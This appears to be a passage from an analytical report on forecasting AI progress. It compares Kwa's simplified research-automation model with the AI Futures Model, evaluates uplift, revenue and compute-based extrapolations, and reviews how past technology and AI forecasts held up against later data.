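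Kwa wrote his model in February 2026, in about 15 hours, as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model. It keeps the equation for software and replaces most of the rest. Research effort is

RE = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour available for each. The automated share follows an S-curve,

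f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E½ ÷ E)^v),

where E½ is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks and v sets how fast automation proceeds from there.

Besides time horizon, d and a separate measure of research taste, Kwa dropped full automation, so AI never does all the work, however good it becomes. Kwa's model also doesn't let people make up for a shortage of one kind of task by doing more of another. Kwa calls leaving out superexponential growth, full automation and substitution between tasks deliberately conservative. Another simplification makes the model less conservative, because labour and computing power can make up for each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model. There they are slight complements, so a shortage of either holds research back.

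Kwa set ranges for present conditions, mostly by educated guesswork, rather than fitting the model to a historical series. For January 2026, f ranges from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. The range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. At the middle of that range, going from half the tasks to 73% requires a 17-fold increase in effective compute.

A short calculation gives a date close to Kwa's forecast. If f starts at 0.375, the middle of its range, effective compute must rise about two-million-fold for f to reach 0.99. With software growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so f reaches 0.99 after 5.7 years, in September 2031. The date moves to the start of 2029 if 1/v is 1.5, and to mid-2034 if it is 4.2. The simulation, which adds AI's effect on research and slower growth in staff and chips after 2029, has a median in 2032. Kwa reports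 that most runs reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI had automated so little before 2025. That is fair for the automation part of the model, but the software equation can still be run backwards. With the middle values used above, no AI help and a β of 1 (the top of Kwa's range), software efficiency falls to zero in early 2025. With a β of 0.6, it does so in late 2023. Allowing for AI's help in 2025 shifts the first date by only about a month.

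AI companies clearly had working software in 2023, so these combinations can't be right. They arise because Kwa drew β and the growth rates independently, although past progress limits which values can occur together. At these growth rates, if β is above 0.5, software must have been improving even faster in earlier years. High values of β delay the forecast, so removing the impossible combinations would probably make the median forecast earlier.

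### Whether more parameters help

Kwa favors a small model because he thinks complex ones, though they can be more accurate, are more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. Even after studying the AI Futures Model closely, he had to talk to its makers for about an hour before he felt he understood it. Readers who can't follow a model have to trust whoever chose its numbers. Kwa left time horizon out of his own model because the large model is sensitive to d.

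The AI Futures Project argues in its defence that forecasters weigh all these factors anyway, and that a model makes them do it "transparently and explicitly" instead of in their heads. On this view, forecasters who leave a factor out of the model still adjust their answer for it, but nobody can inspect the adjustment.

The group's own practice supports this. The December model doesn't treat training data separately. Lifland moved its median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo added a year to his median. Lifland also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than his model's output implied. But he argued that forecasters shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match their overall view, because the mismatch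 probably comes from factors the model omits, and including each of them has a downside.

Overfitting seems the weakest of Kwa's objections, because it happens when a forecaster tunes many parameters to a small amount of data, and the AI Futures Project set most of its model's 33 parameters by judgement. The bigger risk is that a mistake in one parameter goes unnoticed. A small model is easier to check for mistakes, as the zero-software problem shows, and easier to build on. One reader added bottlenecks to Kwa's model and reported that they delayed the result by perhaps two years. Users can also modify the larger model to some extent, by switching off several features.

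But a smaller model doesn't always make fewer assumptions. The large model calculates β from growth rates, which rules out the histories that Kwa's independent draws allow. And leaving out research taste amounts to assuming it makes no separate contribution.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the Automated Coder's level of effective compute. The coding part of their model has three adjustable features: uplift today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty for AI, and the level of effective compute at which AI can do them all. The time horizon method sets that level directly. The uplift method sets how fast uplift is growing today, as a doubling time for uplift minus 1, and calculates the level from that.

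Kwa's equations show why subtracting 1 is a sensible choice. If uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f) and f follows his S-curve, then

uplift − 1 = (E ÷ E½)^v.

When effective compute grows exponentially, uplift minus 1 does too, so the S-curve and the straight-line extrapolation are the same forecast in different units. Kwa's range for 1/v corresponds to doubling times of about 5 to 14 months, with 9 in the middle. Kokotajlo's central doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of that range.

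Kokotajlo's figure rests mainly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Average reported coding uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Some of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

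The group accepts that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argues that only a growing bias would distort the doubling time. This is true if staff exaggerate the AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by a constant factor. If the true figures were a sixth lower, at 1.04 and 3.3, uplift minus 1 would have doubled every 1.2 months. The first figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the growth rate a lot.

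METR (2026) also raised more basic doubts about such surveys. It reviewed an argument about AI research that Anthropic had based partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

Another survey shows how much the choice of period matters. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Their answers came to 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The first two figures imply that uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months, while the forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Starting from 2 in March 2026, uplift would reach Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 in August 2028 at the first rate and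 in 2033 at the second. Value differs from coding speed, for which the median answer was 3 times, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers.

Controlled trials avoid self-reports but can have trouble recruiting representative participants. METR (2026) found that more and more software developers declined to take part in its study because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained less from AI, which would bias the measured speedup downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

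A third possibility is to count output. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers. The uplift is much lower than eight because AI makes code easier to produce, so people write code that wouldn't have been worth writing before.

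### Extrapolating revenue

In the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues plot the leading AI developer's annualised revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. In their model, the ECI rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. They extend the curve to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first achieves an Automated Coder.

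Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The group expects growth to slow and uses central values of five- to sevenfold a year. The group's threshold is also a guess. At those growth rates, a tenfold error in it would move the date by 14 to 17 months.

### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

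Uplift and revenue describe the conditions or results of faster research. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of the acceleration itself, after eleven weeks at Anthropic and about 15 staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

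Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. One way to get close to that figure is to take 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which becomes 1.2 to 2.4 under the same calculation.

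The size of the acceleration also depends on the comparison period. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping noticeably by October 2025, METR's earlier period includes some of that help, so the true acceleration over research without AI is larger.

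Lifland and colleagues used the new figure to filter their simulations, keeping only runs in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. This is a standard way to use data to constrain many parameters at once, because it removes any combination that doesn't match. But an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. The filtered forecast therefore depends on a small set of extreme runs, and on the outer edges of ranges that the forecasters had chosen mostly by judgement. Its median date for an AI that can replace all human researchers is February 2027. The forecast becomes later if runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most runs that match only the November figure.

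The 1.7-fold acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the uplift estimates. In Kwa's model, labour uplift speeds up software research by a factor of uplift^α. Accelerating it 1.7-fold requires an uplift of about 12 if α is 0.21, and 4.6 even if α is 0.35, the top of the range. The required uplift is higher if growth in computing power supplies part of overall progress. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. Either uplift rose a great deal by November, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI was helping in some way other than doing more of the work.

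The filtered runs favour the last explanation. In the median filtered run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. This has some support from P-Zero Research's preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

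## Whether time or compute drives the trend

Extending a straight line through METR's record assumes that progress continues at a steady rate per year. The AI Futures Model instead ties progress to effective compute, so it forecasts slower progress when growth in the chip supply slows. The record fits both views, because AI companies were adding computing power at a fairly steady rate over the same years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive AI models has grown about fivefold a year.

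### Two explanations with the same past

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of one hour today, and that both horizons and computing power have doubled every six months for years. One forecaster thinks horizons double every six months. Another thinks they double whenever compute doubles. From today, compute starts doubling only once a year:

| Years from today | Compute (today = 1) | Horizon if time drives it | Horizon if compute drives it |
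|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1/256 | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
| −2 | 1/16 | 3.75 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 16 | 256 hours | 16 hours |

The two superexponential curves that titotal fitted to METR's data differed slightly over the past, so we could in principle have told them apart with very precise measurements. Here the two forecasts agree exactly at every past date, so more measurements from those years would not help. The forecasters also disagree more about when AI will reach longer horizons. The second expects a 16-hour horizon two years later than the first does, and a 256-hour horizon four years later.

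Mixtures of the two explanations fit just as well. Let H be the horizon, C compute and t the time in years, and write

log₂ H = a + b·t + c·log₂ C.

The horizon doubles b times a year from the passage of time, plus c times for each doubling of compute. In the past, compute and the horizon both doubled twice a year, so the past data show only that b + 2c = 2. Time alone (b = 2, c = 0), compute alone (b = 0, c = 1) and an even mix (b = 1, c = ½) all fit equally well. When compute doubles only once a year, the horizon doubles b + c times a year, which is 2 for time alone, 1 for compute alone and 1.5 for the even mix.

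Statisticians call this problem collinearity. In real data, time and the logarithm of compute are never perfectly correlated, so a regression will still produce values for b and c, but they may be too imprecise to be of much use. If the correlation is r, the standard errors of b and c are 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as they would be with no correlation, which is about 7 times for a correlation of 0.99 and 22 times for 0.999.

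### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what METR's trend would do if compute drives it. Their model has two equations:

H = F(S × C) and Ṡ ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ.

As in the AI Futures Model, S is software efficiency, C is training compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. E is the compute that companies spend on experiments, λ sets how much more progress extra experiments bring, and F can be any smooth function. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of software settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then

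growth rate of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same software. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

The second equation leaves out researchers, so this result assumes that computing power for experiments limits software progress and that extra labour doesn't speed it up. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AIs doing research make software improve faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest it. They also tried adding human researchers, with a weight of about two thirds in research effort, which is far above Kwa's range. Halving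 compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year.

But AI labour can grow much faster than staff numbers. Suppose compute growth fell by half on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold. With the same weights, research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year to keep horizons on their old trend. The coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported grew at a rate of about sevenfold a year, not counting new hires. If those surveys are roughly right and AI helps with the rest of research as much as with coding, AI labour could make up for a compute slowdown for a while.

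The experimental evidence in the note concerns only ε. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain AI models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so compute varies while software doesn't. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A fit with a single slope for all 30 data points, which cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, had an R² of 0.906. The R² rose to 0.949 after they allowed for an inefficient balance of size and training data in some models. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

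The points level off somewhat at the top, and a curve fits them slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families of models. It is still useful, because models of the same generation differ in horizon when they differ in compute, and the passage of time can't explain that difference. However, the evidence doesn't show what drives improvements in software.

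*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by 27%, and a seven-month doubling time would become 9.6 months. If algorithmic progress also halved, the doubling time would be 14 months.

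Some evidence suggests that slower growth in compute would reduce the gains from better algorithms, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate. Certain innovations save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that these innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains in pre-training between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, pre-training is only one part of how companies now improve AI, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

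Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–30 rate. In this forecast, compute grows at roughly its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because 80% horizons are shorter, so more of the doublings needed to reach one month fall in the slow period. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays get longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

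These dates are already outdated. At the doubling rate METR has measured since 2023, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in September 2027, before the projected slowdown starts, so the slowdown would delay only longer horizons or higher reliability. That rate is also hard to reconcile with the model, because it is about 1.5 times the rate for the whole record. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute would have to grow about elevenfold a year instead of fivefold to match it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no sign of such a jump in the largest training runs, although companies' total research compute may have grown faster.

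### Moore's law and Wright's law

Other technologies present the same difficulty. Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form it holds that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

Moore: y = B·e^(−mt)

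Wright: y = B·x^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are parameters.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. For every possible starting year, it fitted each law to the earlier data only and used it to forecast the later costs. It measured the error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast of double the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half. To compare the resulting 37,745 errors, it modelled the square root of each error's absolute size as a linear function of the number of years ahead.

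Wright's law did only slightly better than the other laws tested. The errors of all the laws started at a similar level and grew at nearly the same rate, and differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. The test was also easier for Wright's law because it forecasts the cost at a given level of cumulative production, so anyone who wants a date must forecast production as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found only a slight advantage for Wright's law too. When one of the two laws it compared forecast too high, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

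A relationship that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 explains the near tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10% a year. Moore's law fits perfectly, and so does Wright's law with a 27% fall in cost per doubling. If cumulative production then starts doubling every two years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about 15% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%.

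Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies, so their database had too few exceptions to separate the laws. Combining time and cumulative production in one equation, as William Nordhaus proposed, didn't solve the problem. His law fitted past costs well, but its errors on later costs were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the ranking. Such errors are to be expected with collinearity, because a fit can give time and production large opposite effects that cancel in the old data but not in the new.

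### The argument from semiconductors

When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, readers debated the same choice in the comments. One thought that a straight line in time was safer than a curve in effective compute, at least until investment stopped or AI sped up research massively. The reader argued that Moore's law looks much less regular when plotted against the semiconductor industry's revenue and investment, so a 1990 forecast of chip progress based on those measures would probably have done badly.

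Another reader cited Nagy and colleagues' result in reply, and preferred Wright's law for a new technology because 62 technologies are better evidence than one. Wright's law uses running totals, and cumulative investment fit chip progress notably better than the first plot did, though calendar years fit slightly better than cumulative investment.

Neither fit is strong evidence against compute. A single year's spending is a poor measure of effort because engineers keep what they learned in earlier years even when spending falls. The slightly better fit for years than for cumulative investment means little because both rise so smoothly. Chip makers also used Moore's law as a target, which may have kept progress on schedule, and AI has no close equivalent.

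The fit to cumulative investment stopped at 2010, about when the original Moore's law ended. A participant in the thread expected investment to predict later progress better than years would, but only because companies invested less once progress slowed. Progress could also drive investment in AI. Better AI models attract money that pays for more chips, so some of the correlation between compute and capability may come from capability driving compute.

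One reader asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't change the trend somewhat if a massive one would end it. The answer was a guess that much of progress has to happen in sequence, and that the forces speeding it up and slowing it down roughly cancel unless they are very large. This may be true of chips before 2010, but it gives little reason to expect the forces to keep cancelling if compute growth halves.

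Another objection was that chips are the wrong comparison. Wright's law describes how an industry learns to make something more cheaply, so its counterpart in AI would be the price of running a model as total use grows. Time horizon measures what an AI can do, which should depend more directly on how much compute and research went into it. The Llama and Qwen results support this, at least for training compute.

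### Evidence from inputs that changed pace

To separate time from compute, forecasters need a period when compute growth sped up or slowed down, or developers whose compute grew at different rates. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found a comparable case in manufacturing, American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed, so falling costs were not the main cause of rising production, and production fell when those needs changed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, roughly as Wright's law predicts from cumulative production.

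Across three sets of wartime data, Lafond and colleagues attributed 33%, 60% and 54% of the fall in costs to time, and the rest mostly to experience. Even these unusual data didn't separate the two effects cleanly. In the data on labour hours, time and experience had a correlation of about 0.81, enough to make standard errors about 1.7 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. The estimated yearly fall in costs from time alone was 5–7% with one type of regression and 29% with another. The split for weapons doesn't transfer to AI, but it is a reason to doubt any forecast in which progress depends only on time or only on compute.

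Fewer such comparisons are possible in AI. AI models trained with the same compute in different years show how much software has improved, but the experiments behind those improvements may have used more and more compute. A developer whose compute grows slowly can still copy methods that richer companies found, so comparing companies will tend to understate how much compute matters.

An AI company could avoid both problems by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power for several months and comparing their results. Even a rough answer would help, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports estimates ranging from no substitution between research labour and compute to easy substitution. An industry-wide slowdown around 2028 would be a larger test, but it would come too late for anyone who needs to know whether to expect an Automated Coder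 before then.

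## Tests on data the model had not seen

Forecasters can test a growth curve on data that had no part in fitting it. One way is to fit the curve to the earlier part of a record and check how well it predicts the rest. Another is to publish a forecast and later compare it with what happened. The first test uses existing data and takes an afternoon, but the person running it usually knows how the later data turned out. Nobody knows the outcome when a forecast is published, but getting one result can take years.

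### Replaying METR's record

To run a held-out test, a forecaster chooses a cut-off date, fits the model to the data before it, forecasts the later points, and scores those forecasts against what happened. The forecaster then repeats the test with later cut-off dates, because a good score on a single date could be luck.

The six time horizons that illustrated the line fit earlier are enough for a small version, with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours added at the end. Straight lines fitted to the logarithms at three cut-offs give these forecasts, in minutes:

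| Data up to | Doubling time | GPT-5 (measured: 214) | Opus 4.5 (measured: 320) | Opus 4.6 (measured: about 720) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 144 days | 151 | 254 | 362 |
| August 2025 | 138 days | – | 302 | 437 |
| November 2025 | 137 days | – | – | 447 |

All six forecasts are too low, by between 6% and a factor of two. This is weak evidence that progress sped up, because three of the six are for the same AI model, Opus 4.6, and all three fall within METR's 95% interval for it, which starts at 318 minutes.

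*The Customer Is the Builder* reports a much bigger miss from a held-out test with a cut-off of February 2025, when coding agents arrived. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's was 3.6 times as long as predicted. That is almost two doublings, or about a year of progress at the long-run rate. The cut-off explains part of the difference. o3 came out two months later, so this fit leaves it out, while every fit in the table above includes it and is steeper as a result. The cut-off was also chosen with the knowledge that progress had sped up around then, and a cut-off just before a known speed-up will produce a large miss.

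Revised data can distort such a test too. The April forecast of 151 minutes for GPT-5 is slightly higher than METR's original estimate of 138 minutes, but almost a third lower than the revised estimate of 214. A fair test would also give the model only the numbers that existed in April 2025, before METR revised the series. Almost nobody does this, because the old figures are harder to find.

The choice of benchmark is harder to correct for. METR published the time horizon measure in 2025, after seeing that it rose in a nearly straight line. A replay that starts in 2022 therefore uses a measure that no forecaster had then, and leaves out the measures they did have. Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that current AI systems fail, as Kwa and colleagues point out. Scores on such a test start near zero and can only rise, so a collection of popular benchmarks will overstate how regularly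 AI improves.

Which data the forecaster holds out also matters. Nguyen and Fithian scored four ways of estimating time horizons by fitting each to four fifths of the data and predicting successes and failures in the remaining fifth. They used proper scoring rules, which forecasters can't expect to improve their scores on by misstating their real probabilities. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Their new estimates scored better than METR's. This is a reason to trust the individual horizons more, but it isn't evidence about where the trend goes next, because their statistical models don't use release dates.

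### How errors grow with distance

METR's record is too short to show how far ahead a trend stays useful, but other technologies have longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used nearly the same database that Nagy and colleagues used to compare Moore's law and Wright's law. For each of 53 technologies, they started from every possible year in the record and forecast every later cost up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the latest six years of data available at its starting year. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

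Farmer and Lafond's forecasting rule starts from the latest measurement and adds the average yearly change. A forecaster who uses it assumes that a surprise is permanent, while one who uses a fitted line assumes that the next point will fall back towards the old trend. In the April 2025 row of the METR table, the fitted line passes well below o3. Farmer and Lafond's rule starts from o3 and gives 204 minutes for GPT-5, 339 for Opus 4.5 and 475 for Opus 4.6. All three forecasts are closer to the measurements than the line's, though the one for Opus 4.5 is slightly too high. Some of the apparent speed-up in the table therefore comes from the choice of forecasting rule.

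If the yearly surprises are independent, the expected squared error of the rule (in logarithms) is

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from new surprises piling up. The second comes from having estimated the rate from a short record, and it grows with the square of the distance. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back.

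The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies. Surprises tended to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often preceded another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it at 0.63, which made the predicted errors match the observed ones across nearly all distances. With that correction and their figures for transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year, one standard deviation of error comes to:

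| Years ahead | Error factor with six years of data | Error factor with 17 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 23 | 9 |

An error factor of 2.6 is about two years' progress for transistors, so a five-year forecast of when they would reach a given price would typically miss by about two years. Dates weren't much easier to predict for technologies that improved quickly, because those technologies also had larger surprises, roughly in proportion.

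The test relies partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond also chose the value 0.63 using the same errors it was meant to explain, though one number fitted to over 6,000 forecasts leaves little room for overfitting.

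Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic because real progress was slightly slower than the trend. In METR's series, progress has so far been faster than the trend. Costs may also be a poor guide to AI capabilities, but the basic lesson probably still applies. METR's original trend covered six years, so in a forecast for the mid-2030s, error in the estimated growth rate is as large a problem as new surprises.

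### METR's check against older models

METR also tested its trend backward in time, on older AI models. Kwa and colleagues started with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and used only the longer tasks. After they added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, time horizons appeared to double about every six months. The doubling time was about three months when they used only the 2024 models. Because they had only two models from 2023, they didn't think either estimate was robust enough to extrapolate.

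They therefore wrote 66 very short tasks and used them to test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time over the whole period from 2019 was 207 days, compared with 172 days for the recent models on the longer tasks. The difference is within the margin of error, and they concluded that the trends agree.

This is a better test than most replays because nobody had measured the old models on this scale when the recent trend first appeared, and the trend could have failed it. A doubling time of 172 days, counted back from o3's 110 minutes, implies a horizon of about 0.75 seconds for GPT-2. METR measured two seconds, so the estimate was off by a factor of less than three over 13 doublings, which is a good result. A constant doubling time of three months would have implied a horizon of a quarter of a millisecond for GPT-2.

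The test depends heavily on the new short tasks, though. GPT-3 solved none of the longer tasks and GPT-3.5 solved about 1%, so their horizons come almost entirely from the short tasks, which METR designed after seeing the recent trend. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that success rates jump between the short tasks and the longer ones, so the two sets may not belong on one scale.

The old models fitted the slower rate and clearly ruled out a constant doubling time of three months. But in METR's revised series, horizons since 2024 have doubled every 89 days, or about three months. Agreement with the past was evidence about the average rate since 2019, though it was a poor guide to which of the two rates would hold for the next year.

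Kwa and colleagues cite earlier work by David Owen (2024) and Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who used computing power and other measures to forecast AI scores on particular benchmarks. These scores can't go above 100%, and near the top a forecast can be only a few points off and still be badly wrong about how often the AI fails.

### Biological anchors and one bad parameter

The best-known forecast from before the current boom is now history, but enough time has passed to check its inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI companies would have enough computing power to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. Her report used "biological anchors", guesses at the required computation based on things like the human brain or the whole of evolution. It put AGI in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with its own development,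 which brought the median forward to about 2040, or to 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

That post, on Scott Alexander's blog, relies on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on companies' spending and the price of computing power, but ignored the increasing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this parameter accounts for roughly three quarters of the error.

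The post describes the distance to AGI in this model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in almost 22 years, by about 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would take just under 12 years, until about 2032. Correcting algorithmic progress alone gives 2033, and Crox's full recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image recognition. The computing power needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for AGI. Using the study's figure unchanged would have moved the rough date only to 2038, so most of the error came from the study. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the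 measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Nobody has tested the 2030 date, so it can't confirm that the model was right and only a parameter was wrong. Crox updated the model on new data by replacing old inputs with measured ones, and the result can only be as good as the guess about how much computation AGI needs. The record does show that a forecaster can get most of the inputs right and still be wrong by more than a decade. The original report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised it for treating important rates as fixed numbers. With wider ranges, readers might have seen how much the forecast depended on those rates.

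### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025 the AI Digest asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 respondents with the results:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
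| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Because the organisers fixed the questions in advance, nobody could pick the measures that made forecasters look good. Forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was a little over half of what the median respondent expected, while Cybench rose by 47 points instead of the predicted 27. Revenue was almost double the forecast. Part of that gap came from the outdated $4.7 billion baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold even from the correct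 starting point, while many respondents assumed two- to threefold growth.

The results also involved some judgement. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have beaten the forecast by more. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.

The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon, so they do not represent expert opinion. Those who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year benchmark forecasts as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on these forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about 2030.

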